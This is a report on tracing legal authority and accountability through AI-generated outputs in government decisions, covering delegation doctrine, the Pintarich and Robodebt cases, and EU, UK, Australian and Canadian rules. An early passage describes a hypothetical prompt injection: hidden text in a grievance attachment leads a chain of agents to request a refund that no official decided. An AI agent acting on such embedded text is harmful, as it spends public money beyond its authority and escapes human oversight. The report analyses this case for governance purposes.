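# Tracing human authority through chains of AI-generated outputs in government decisions

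## What it means to trace a decision back to a person

Governments have long worked in stages when making decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a benefit or leaves prison early. One official gathers the papers, another summarises them, someone recommends an outcome, and a person with the legal power to decide signs. AI systems now do some of this work, mostly summarising, scoring and drafting, and in some offices software also carries out the result. Tracing such a decision means working back from its effect on the person concerned to a human who had the power to make it, and finding out whether that human actually made it.

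A *chain* is the full sequence of human and AI steps, from the first input to the decision's effect on a person. An *intermediate output* is anything an AI system produces that a later step relies on, such as a summary, score, ranking or draft. An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts through software tools, often over many steps, and may pass tasks to other agents.

### Output, decision and action

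In a disability benefit claim, a model might read the papers and return an eligibility score of 0.31. The score is an output, information that by itself changes nothing for the claimant. An official then resolves to refuse the claim, which is a decision. Payment software stops the monthly transfer, which is an action. Any of these can happen without the others. A score may go unread, and a payment system may keep paying a claim that an official refused weeks ago. The troubling case is when the software stops a payment without anyone having decided to stop it.

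Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) describe a case in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* in which three agents handle citizens' grievances for an Indian state revenue department, under a local revenue officer called a tahsildar. An intake agent reads and classifies each grievance, a department agent looks up the land record and drafts a response, and an action agent updates the file, sends the notice and can refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. One grievance arrives with a scanned attachment containing text that the model can read but a person cannot see. The hidden text states that the matter is closed in the citizen's favour and calls for a refund of 5,000 rupees. The intake agent summarises the attachment faithfully. The department agent treats that summary as ordinary case material, writes a reply closing the grievance and sends the action agent a request for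 the refund. No component has malfunctioned, but the refund is about to be paid without any human having decided to pay it.

In this report, a decision is the settling of a matter by a person or office with the power to settle it, though the law has its own tests for what counts. Some authors use "decision" for the moment when planning software adopts a model's text as its next step. Engineers have good reason to mark that moment, because they can put a control there. But when tracing authority, calling it a decision could lead people to mistake a software event for an official one, so this report treats the planner's choice as another intermediate output.

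### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month with ten caseworkers. For each claim, one model summarises the medical file, a second scores eligibility and a third drafts the letter to the claimant. A caseworker approves the result, and an AI agent then starts or stops the payment.

The statute gives the head of the service the power to decide claims, but the head never sees most of them. The head is therefore the *principal*, the person or office on whose behalf an AI system or another person acts. The caseworkers, and perhaps the agent, work under a *delegation*, in which a principal passes a limited part of its authority to another person or an AI agent.

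Each caseworker has 1,000 claims a month. Twenty working days of seven hours give 8,400 minutes, or 8.4 minutes per claim. Phone calls, meetings and difficult cases leave less time for the easy ones. A head of service who tried to decide every claim personally would have about 50 seconds for each.

### Four questions

A trace has to answer four questions. Who held the power? Who exercised it? What did they rely on? Who answers for it?

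*Decisional authority* is the legal or institutional power to settle a matter, held by an identifiable person or office. In the benefits office, the statute names the holder. Who exercised the authority on a particular claim is a question of fact. The head may have decided, a caseworker may have decided on the head's behalf, or a caseworker may have clicked through a refusal that the score had in effect already fixed. Establishing both who held the authority and who exercised it gives *attribution*, the identification of the person or office to whom the decision belongs.

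A caseworker may have read the medical file, only the summary, or only the score. Finding out what a decision-maker relied on requires *provenance*, the record of what went into an output, which system or person produced it, and when. It also requires a *decision record*, the stored evidence that lets someone later reconstruct the decision and its grounds.

*Answerability* means that the person to whom the decision belongs can and must give the reasons for it and bear the consequences. The idea comes from political science. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee. The actor must explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses "answerability" only for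 the first step, giving reasons, while the wider sense used here includes the consequences. Being able to give reasons matters as much as having a duty to give them. A tribunal can summon a caseworker who approved a refusal in forty seconds, but the caseworker will have little to tell it, and an account of how the software works is no substitute for the caseworker's reasons. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that accountability means little if the people whom a system affects have no formal way to demand changes to it.

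People can know which body made a decision without knowing what it relied on or who will answer for it. In December 2024 the Parole Board of Tasmania barred Sue Neill-Fraser, who was on parole after 13 years in prison for murdering her partner, from telling the media that she was innocent. It replaced the condition with a broader one in May 2025, according to Pulse Tasmania's *Parole board lifts media gag order on Susan Neill-Fraser, law centre says*. The board was known to have imposed the condition, but what it had relied on came out only through her legal challenge. The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* reported in September 2026 that the document justifying the condition cited case law that did not exist and that an AI system had probably invented. The Supreme Court heard that the board's secretary had prepared the document with AI help,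 according to TGCOM24's *Atti giuridici scritti e inventati dall'AI, il caso shock dell'Australia*. The judge declared the order invalid, on grounds that included a denial of procedural fairness. The state's Attorney-General said that the board was independent, that the government had no role in its decisions, and that he would write to its chair for an explanation.

South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, answered publicly for errors in a draft national AI policy before anyone had established how they arose. The government withdrew the draft in April 2026 because AI had apparently invented several of its academic citations, and Malatsi admitted that his department had missed them, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that a civil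 rights group counted at least six invented citations among the 67 sources. Malatsi was inferring the cause when he called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation" for the errors in his own department's document. He apologised publicly but promised consequences for the people who had drafted and checked the document, so they are likely to be penalised rather than him.

The same article describes an American report on children's health from May 2025 that cited nonexistent studies. Some web addresses in the report still contained a marker that people often take as a sign of ChatGPT, an accidental trace of the report's origin. The White House press secretary attributed the errors to formatting. The article also reports that Deloitte confirmed generative AI had introduced errors into a report it wrote for Australia's employment department, and that it refunded part of its fee.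 A refund settles the contract without identifying which official, if any, relied on the report.

The invented grievance office has a different gap. Its chart of authority is in order, with the tahsildar at the top, but the question of who exercised the power has no answer in the case of the 5,000 rupees.

### Many hands

Bureaucracies faced these questions long before they had computers. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described what is now usually called the problem of many hands, a name he gave it. So many officials contribute to a government decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected two common solutions, blaming the person at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and what they willed.

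Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that a failure is easier to trace to particular people when it is described narrowly. Nobody may be the cause of all the environmental harm from a vast oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because a competent official should expect the common patterns of fault. He criticises the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 for refusing to name individuals and for writing sentences such as "information was not shared", which don't tell a reformer whose job needs redesigning. In the benefits office, one can probably identify who set the score below which the model recommends refusal, even if there is no good answer to who is to blame for the wrongful refusals.

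Thompson concedes that the faults of everyone involved, added together, may still not account for all of the harm. He proposes appointing named overseers who must watch the organisation's structure and correct its defects, so that next time there is someone to blame even if many people contributed to the harm. He notes the irony that this adds to the number of people involved.

When an office uses software, its decisions also depend on people outside the office. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits an analysis that Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, published in 1996. She observed that no single person in a software company is responsible for every development decision, that separate teams write separate modules, and that programs depend on other programs and on hardware. Machine learning involves still more people. Some choose the data and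 define the task, others select and train the model, others monitor it in use, and many start from a model that many people at another company built. Many people whom the head of the service has never met worked on each of the benefits office's three models.

### What AI chains add

A chain of AI outputs differs from a larger bureaucracy in that its work arrives finished. The caseworker opens a claim and finds the summary, score and letter already complete. They can agree with one click, but disagreeing means opening the medical file and writing a new letter. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how AI drafting makes decisions easy to approve while the routing of work makes them hard to verify, until the layer that prepares decisions governs in practice and those with formal authority act on what it has prepared.

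Junior officials have always drafted decisions for their superiors, who could ask them whether they had read the file and which points were doubtful. A superior who receives a model's draft has no such person to ask. Doubts can also be lost as a case passes from one document to the next. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), which discusses organisations generally, takes the central problem to be whether the grounds that matter survive the steps by which shared reasoning becomes an authorised commitment. Suppose a doctor writes that a claimant can walk fifty metres on a good day. The summary omits "on a good day", the score counts the claimant as mobile, and the letter states that the medical evidence shows an ability to walk. Each step is a roughly fair rendering of the one before.

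Adding a step also costs almost nothing when it is a model call, whereas another stage of human review needs another salary, which limits the number of stages. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) analyses the consequences for software teams whose AI agents write code faster than people can read it. It separates authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to reconstruct in the time available what went into the decision and how it could be wrong. A "responsibility vacuum" exists when a decision has been made and nobody had both the authority and the capacity for it. While the rate at which decisions arrive for approval (G) stays at or below the rate at which a person can properly verify them (H), approval can rest on understanding. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, the reviewer falls back on proxies such as a row of passed checks, and approval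 becomes a ritual. If a careful look at a medical file took twenty minutes (again an invented figure), each caseworker could verify 420 claims a month but would be approving 1,000.

Romanchuk and Bondar offer an argument, with no measurements and no estimate of τ. It assumes that every decision needs its own human approval and that nobody takes responsibility for decisions in batches. An office could change the second condition, so the argument does not establish that benefits offices have crossed any threshold. It seems hard to dispute their more modest observation that the system logs the same approval whether the reviewer studied the file or glanced at a green tick. A log of approvals therefore cannot show *meaningful review*, which is human review by someone with the information, time, competence and power to change the result. They add that more automated checks make the problem worse,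 because each check gives the reviewer another reassuring signal but no extra time. That may be too pessimistic about the quality of the decisions, since checks do catch errors. The office's letters could become more accurate while fewer of them receive meaningful review.

The largest difference from the old bureaucracy is that several steps in a row may have no human author. In the grievance office, the refund request began as hidden text in an attachment, but by the time it reached the action agent, it appeared to have the authority of every agent it had passed through. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for AI agents, would require each entry in an agent system's log to record the principal, the planning agent, the executing agent, the tool, the authority relied on and the constraints checked. If a coordinating agent instead summarizes a subordinate agent's work as "the agent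 decided X", readers of the log can't tell whether someone delegated the step or the software took it on its own. The phrase also makes it easy to blame the software. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but has no intentions.

Machines make tracing easier in one respect, because an office can store every version of every summary, along with the time and the model that produced it. Nobody has managed that for corridor conversations between officials. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms back through pre-trained models as a technical challenge that people can address. But a complete log of the benefits office might show which file the first model read, what score the second model returned and when the payment stopped, and still contain only one human act, a caseworker's click. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gaps"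 for the problem of whether that click can make the caseworker responsible for everything that led to it.

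## Establishing who holds the power to decide

Tracing a decision starts with documents that existed before the claim arrived. For the hypothetical benefits office, these are the statute, any instrument in which the head of the service passed power to others, and any provision that lets a computer decide. Software logs come later and can identify the caseworker who clicked, but the click settles the claim only if that caseworker had the power to do so.

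### Working down from the statute

The power to decide usually comes from a section of an Act, and the version in force on the day of the decision applies. An organisation chart cannot replace the Act, because it cannot transfer a power that the legislature gave to someone else.

The same section normally names the holder by office, not by personal name. Its exact wording affects how much is left to decide. If the head "must" refuse anyone who earns above a fixed limit, there is little to decide once the earnings are known. But if the head "may" refuse a claimant when "satisfied" that the claimant can work, someone has to weigh the evidence and become satisfied. Most of the legal problems with software arise from powers that require someone to be satisfied in this way.

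The next step is to find out who else may use the power. The statute may let the head delegate it, perhaps only to staff above a certain grade. The head must have made the delegation before the date of the decision, and it must cover this type of claim. A caseworker who exceeds a limit in the staff manual has broken an office rule, but the decision may still be legally effective if the delegation itself has no such limit.

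The last item to check is any rule that lets a computer act. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which is drafting advice for Australian agencies and not law, defines automated decision-making broadly enough to include summaries, recommendations and data matching. It requires express legislative authority only where the system itself makes the administrative decision. The benefits office therefore has to work out what each of its systems does. The summary and letter models prepare material for someone else. The payment agent doesn't need its own authority to decide, as long as it acts only after a person has decided.

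The scoring model is harder to classify. Its score is advice if caseworkers are free to depart from it and sometimes do, but the model is effectively making the decision if an office rule obliges them to accept the score. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) describes an Australian tool of the second kind, which sets funding packages for older people. The human assessors who enter the data have to accept its result.

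Outsiders may struggle even to establish who holds the power to decide. Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. The commissioner recommended that agencies publish the statute that gives them this power and state whether they use it.

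### Officials who act as the minister

In Britain and countries with similar systems of government, an official may have had the power to decide even if no written delegation exists. This principle comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had signed a wartime order requisitioning a factory, and the company objected that the people empowered by the regulations had never considered the matter themselves. Lord Greene rejected the objection. He reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, and that the minister answers to Parliament for it and for choosing an official too junior to do the work competently.

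Later courts have insisted that an official who decides on a minister's behalf is not exercising delegated power. *Government Powers* (2020), a set of barristers' slides from FTB Chambers, collects the cases in which judges describe the official as the minister's "alter ego". The head of the benefits office is not a minister, so the principle might not apply to that office, which would be wise to put its delegations in writing.

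A statute can also exclude the principle by requiring the minister to act personally. In *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law*, Daly discusses *Davis* (2023), where the minister had told officials to pass on only the immigration requests they judged to be exceptional. The High Court of Australia held that officials could not do this, because the Act reserved that assessment to the minister. A department that gave the same screening to a model would face the same objection, even if the minister personally signed every case the model passed on.

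How much a decision matters to the person concerned may also limit the principle, although judges have disagreed about this. Daly's *Escape from Carltona?* considers the question through *R v Adams* (2020). The UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention solely because a more junior minister, not the Secretary of State, had considered the order that detained him. The ruling came more than forty years after the order.

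Software could arguably take the official's place. Lord Greene's practical reason, the volume of work, applies at least as strongly to a service with 10,000 claims a month, and the minister would still answer to Parliament. Treating the use of a model as another way of devolving a minister's work also has an attraction for courts, because a judge would not need to understand how the model works and could ask only whether the minister was entitled to hand this kind of decision to this kind of system.

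Lord Greene left it to Parliament, not judges, to scrutinise the choice of a suitable official. He also assumed that the official was a person whom the minister could question and discipline. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, argues that the *Carltona* doctrine cannot cope with decisions made by algorithms, or even with their help. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court justice, is more cautious. In *AI and Public Law*, a speech to government lawyers, he said that nobody can assume that *Carltona* extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a human permits "delegation" to a machine.

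Sales's lecture is not legally binding, but his position seems the safer one for an office to plan around. He thinks the legal power to decide may not be a significant issue where software assists an official who is actively deciding. He is concerned about systems that decide alone, or that a person supervises from a distance without taking part in individual cases. Where the statute gives a discretion, he suggests that using software could be lawful if the human can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data. The benefits office would have trouble meeting the last condition whenever a caseworker reads only the summary.

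### Three legal answers

Australian statutes usually specify who legally makes an automated decision. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the Secretary of the department may arrange for computer programs under the Secretary's control to be used for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. A decision made by the program counts as the Secretary's. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel treats this as the standard pattern and requires drafters to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. But it also allows the nominee to be "the entity itself" where an agency has its own legal personality, which largely defeats the purpose of requiring a natural person.

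A clause like this gives a claimant a definite person to challenge, so nobody can argue that a refusal was no one's decision. It settles who held the power to decide and, by a legal fiction, who exercised it, but it cannot supply the reasons for the refusal. The Secretary may never have heard of the claimant and may be unable to explain the refusal without asking the people who run the system.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the matter involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The act is then attributed to the authority that runs the system, and no official needs to be named. Applying an earnings limit could qualify, but assessing whether a claimant's pain prevents work almost certainly could not.

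A German benefits office would more likely come under a separate, looser rule for social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. It permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. New Zealand's recent approach is closer to section 35a. The New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) announced a law that widens the use of automated welfare decisions, and a commitment to use them only for straightforward matters that require no discretion. The minister described this as delegating decisions "to an automated process". Sales warns British officials not to assume they can do this, but in New Zealand a statute now authorises it.

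Under US law, whether an agency may hand over a decision depends largely on who receives the power. In *United States Telecom Association v FCC* (2004), Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission the power to decide which parts of their networks the big telephone companies had to share with competitors, and the commission had let state regulators settle part of the question. A federal appeals court presumed that an agency may delegate to its own subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has affirmatively authorised it, partly because it becomes less clear who is accountable when an outsider decides. Agencies may still take facts and advice from outsiders.

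It is unclear where software fits into this scheme, because a model running on an agency's own computers is neither a subordinate officer nor an outside party. The company that built the model is an outside party, however, and it may have chosen the score below which the benefits office refuses claims. If it did, and the office never examined that choice, an American claimant could argue that the company was setting eligibility policy, even if a caseworker had approved every refusal.

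An Australian clause could treat a computer's wrongful refusal as the Secretary's decision, whereas Germany's section 35a might have prevented the office from automating that refusal at all. I expect the German restriction to do more for claimants with complicated cases, but it requires an official for every matter that calls for judgement. If the office can't hire enough officials, their judgement may become a formality, whereas under the Australian approach it is at least clear that a machine made the decision.

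### Australia's unfinished reform

Australia has many statutory provisions authorising automated decisions but no general law governing them. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions across 11 federal agencies. The Attorney-General's Department's November 2024 consultation paper, *Use of automated decision making by government*, identified 46 instances in primary legislation. Only some of these included safeguards. In 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, criticised this piecemeal approach and recommended a consistent legal framework.

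Progress since then has been slow. The consultation closed in January 2025, and in August *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025) still described a framework as under consideration. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing one, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports.

Meanwhile, the government was seeking much wider powers for one agency. Its bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, would let computer programs exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form "a state of mind". Brennan and colleagues, of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, knew of no precedent in Australian law for expressly automating discretionary decisions. They asked Parliament to specify which officers would be legally responsible for such decisions.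 They also objected to a clause that would let the minister add to the list of automated provisions by legislative instrument, without a new Act.

Parliament has since passed the bill, as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026* confirms. The House of Representatives had amended it in July, so the clauses as introduced are not a reliable guide to the current law. The Senate amendments in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) include no change to automated decisions, but one specifies, down to the public service grade, which employees of the scheme's regulator may ban a provider.

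On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member, introduced a private member's bill for a single mandatory framework. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, with a power to override the system. She complained that the government's late fix for the aged care tool applied only to results that are "clearly incorrect". The bill's introduction did not commit the government to anything. For now, someone tracing an Australian decision has to check the relevant Act for a computer clause and read what it covers.

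### The tax letter that nobody read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed about whether anyone had made a decision, even though the delegation and authorisation were in order. Section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act gives the Commissioner of Taxation the power to remit, or cancel, the general interest charge that accumulates on unpaid tax. The Commissioner had delegated this power to the office of Deputy Commissioner, and an officer in Hobart, Ian Celantano, was authorised to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. His authorisation had no monetary limit, but he thought he could remit no more than $75,000 because an internal policy set that maximum for officers at his level.

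Joseph Pintarich had failed to file four years of tax returns on time. On 10 November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement for $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The request went to Celantano, who spoke with Pintarich by telephone in early December. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing so he could show his bank. Celantano's note recorded only that Pintarich was to pay the tax while the office went on considering the interest.

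Celantano then typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters, one of hundreds in use. The system produced a letter dated 8 December and sent it out from another location, under the Deputy Commissioner's name. Celantano did not read it. In the letter the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The sum was $317,672.29 less than the November total. In court, Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter.

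Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on the due date. Meanwhile, statements showing a growing balance kept arriving. When the accountant asked what was happening, Celantano said he was still reviewing the request. He later recommended refusing most of it. In May 2015 a second Deputy Commissioner demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days, and that August told Pintarich that the December letter had been an error. A year after the demand, the Deputy Commissioner named on the letter agreed to cancel part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again.

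All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant what Pintarich had taken it to mean, that the payment would clear both tax and interest, but he still lost. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, in the majority, held that a decision to remit interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about giving Pintarich time to pay, but nobody had reached one about the interest. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

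Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano had the authority, had the request before him and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared this to dictating a letter, receiving a faulty typescript and signing it without checking. A court order is still a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended. He also found it artificial for the tax office to stand by the part of the letter that set the payment date while disowning the part about interest. He predicted that the expectation of a human mental process behind every decision was fast becoming "an artefact of the past".

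Huggins reports that the High Court refused in October 2018 to hear a further appeal. She regards the refusal as a missed opportunity, and *Deliberation and automation* (2019) similarly calls for a more flexible reading of administrative law.

### Deliberation against reliance

The majority's position is stronger than the sad facts suggest. Section 8AAG lets the Commissioner cancel interest on late-paid tax only when satisfied that certain conditions are met. If a letter nobody has read can be a decision, that requirement can be met by accident. Citizens should also be able to rely on the majority's rule. Someone who receives a refusal that no official has read could argue that no one has decided the claim and that the office still has to do so.

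An agency is better placed than the person affected to prove whether an officer reached a conclusion, because the agency and the officer hold the evidence of what the officer was thinking. Pintarich could not have known in December 2014 that Celantano had not read the letter. The majority said that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a conclusion, but in this case Celantano's own testimony, notes and later conduct were enough.

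Kerr's approach protects people who rely on official letters, and it need not bind an agency to every mistake. He noted that an agency can sometimes treat a decision as invalid because of a serious legal error and make it again. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue that. The court did not decide whether the letter might bind the tax office as a contract or through estoppel, a rule that can hold someone to a representation another person has relied on, because Pintarich raised those arguments too late.

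It is harder to judge whether the majority were right that this would seldom happen. Huggins offers the 29 automation provisions as evidence against them. But where a statute already treats the computer's decision as the office-holder's, the absence of a human mental process should not matter in the same way. Legislatures can go further and treat a decision as made when none was. Under the recent NDIS amendments, if the agency does not decide a request for reassessment within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused and the person can seek a review.

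The problem in *Pintarich* arises in offices without such a clause, where a human is supposed to decide and software writes the letter. A template repeats its mistakes, so someone may notice them, but a generative model can write a different letter each time. Mismatches between the officer's conclusion and the text would probably become more common, and I find Kerr's scepticism on this point more convincing than the majority's reassurance.

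### If the caseworker never opened the draft

Suppose the head of the benefits office has validly delegated refusals and awards to caseworkers, and the statute has no computer clause. A caseworker reads the medical file, concludes that the claimant qualifies, and clicks "approve" without opening the draft letter, which is a refusal, and the letter goes out.

On the majority's approach, nobody has refused the claim, because nobody concluded that it should fail. The claimant can therefore insist that the caseworker decide it. Under Kerr's approach, the letter would probably count as a refusal by the caseworker in the head's name, and the claimant would have to challenge it, perhaps within a deadline. The majority's approach, which hurt Pintarich, would therefore be better for this claimant than the dissent that favoured him.

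Suppose that the caseworker approved forty refusals from a list of scores without opening any of the files or letters. A general conclusion that people with low scores should be refused seems not to be enough for the majority, who relied on a finding that the decision-maker has to attend to the application and the reasons given for it. On their approach there may be no decision in any of the forty cases, though proving this would require an admission from the caseworker or a record of which files the caseworker opened. Kerr would more readily find that the caseworker made forty decisions, all open to challenge for the lack of any real consideration.

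An Australian-style clause treats decisions made by the operation of a computer program as decisions of the head of the office. It would cover these forty refusals only if the program made them, and an office that has assured claimants that a caseworker decides every case will find that awkward to argue later. To rely on the clause, the office has to settle beforehand which refusals the software makes and which its caseworkers make, and check that the clause covers the kind of judgement involved.

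## What the law requires of those who use automated decisions

A valid delegation gives the benefits office the power to refuse a claim, but other rules govern how it may use software to do so. Some require a human decision-maker. Others require the office to keep records, tell claimants that it uses AI, give reasons, or let claimants challenge the result. These rules come from data protection law, AI regulation and governments' instructions to their own departments, and they do not all cover the same decisions.

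### Robodebt and the missing legal basis

Safeguards cannot make a decision lawful if the statute does not permit it. Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. The tax records showed annual income, but the law based benefits on fortnightly income. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. A student who earned nothing during six months on benefits and A$26,000 in the following six months would be treated as earning A$1,000 a fortnight throughout, so she would seem to owe money for months in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing.

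To dispute a debt, people often had to find payslips from years earlier. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the department did not appeal those rulings and kept using the method. The government conceded this only in November 2019, in a test case in the Federal Court. Six months later it announced refunds of A$721 million on about 470,000 debts.

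The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the cabinet approved the scheme, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The Commission recommended the general legal framework that Australia is still preparing, along with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. An unlawful debt remains unlawful even if a computer clause of the Australian kind makes it the departmental Secretary's decision.

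### The position in December 2026

If the benefits office is in the EU, two laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, places duties on the *controller*, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, which here is the office. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects for them. The EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a score can be such a decision if someone else draws strongly on it, so Article 22 may still cover a refusal even if a caseworker clicked to approve it.

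The AI Act (2024) regulates "high-risk" AI systems. It divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The scoring model clearly fits that description, and the payment agent may too. The summary and letter models might be exempt as merely preparatory tools. A provider that claims this exemption has to document its assessment, and can't claim it for a system that profiles people.

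Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text of the Act.

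Older systems have even longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if someone significantly changes its design after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system counts as on the market from when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. If a vendor first sold a scoring system in mid-2027 and its design had not changed, the benefits office could buy it in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

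In December 2026, therefore, an EU claimant's enforceable rights over an automated refusal come mainly from the GDPR and national administrative law. The office can still use the AI Act's duties as a specification, because a system bought now without logs or an override may need expensive changes before 2030.

### A human decision-maker

Article 22 of the GDPR allows a fully automated decision in three situations: it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and sets safeguards. A benefits office has no contract with claimants, and consent means little from someone who needs the money, so the office would need a law. Its medical files are protected more strictly because health data is one of the GDPR's "special categories". An automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest,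 and safeguards are again required.

Britain inherited the same Article 22, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026), the old safeguards still apply to earlier decisions that they covered. *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the new approach as permission with safeguards, unless special category data is involved. A British lender can therefore automate more freely than before, but a disability benefits office gains little, because Article 22B still requires either explicit consent, or substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority, for decisions using special category data.

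Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. A minister could therefore settle a question that would otherwise depend on what the caseworker did. The same section of the Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A caseworker who approved forty refusals without opening a file would satisfy that test but probably not the one in Article 22A.

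Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a human to make each decision, so a fully automated refusal could comply with both and still breach the GDPR.

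The Act also has a general duty on staff knowledge of AI, which already applies, but the European Parliament and Council softened it in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Until Article 26 applies, this duty is a weak guarantee that the benefits office will have a competent caseworker.

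Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that it covers systems that support a decision at any point, even where an officer makes the final one, so it avoids the argument over what "solely" means. The directive has four impact levels, from brief and reversible effects to irreversible and perpetual ones. A department determines a system's level by completing a compulsory questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

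Under the directive's 2023 version, a system could decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human had to make the final decision at levels III and IV. Refusing a long-term disability benefit could well reach level III. The government reviews the directive periodically, and GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on an official wiki, listed further changes for late spring 2025, so a department needs to check the current version for its exact duties. The department also fills in the questionnaire itself, which gives it some influence over how strict those duties will be.

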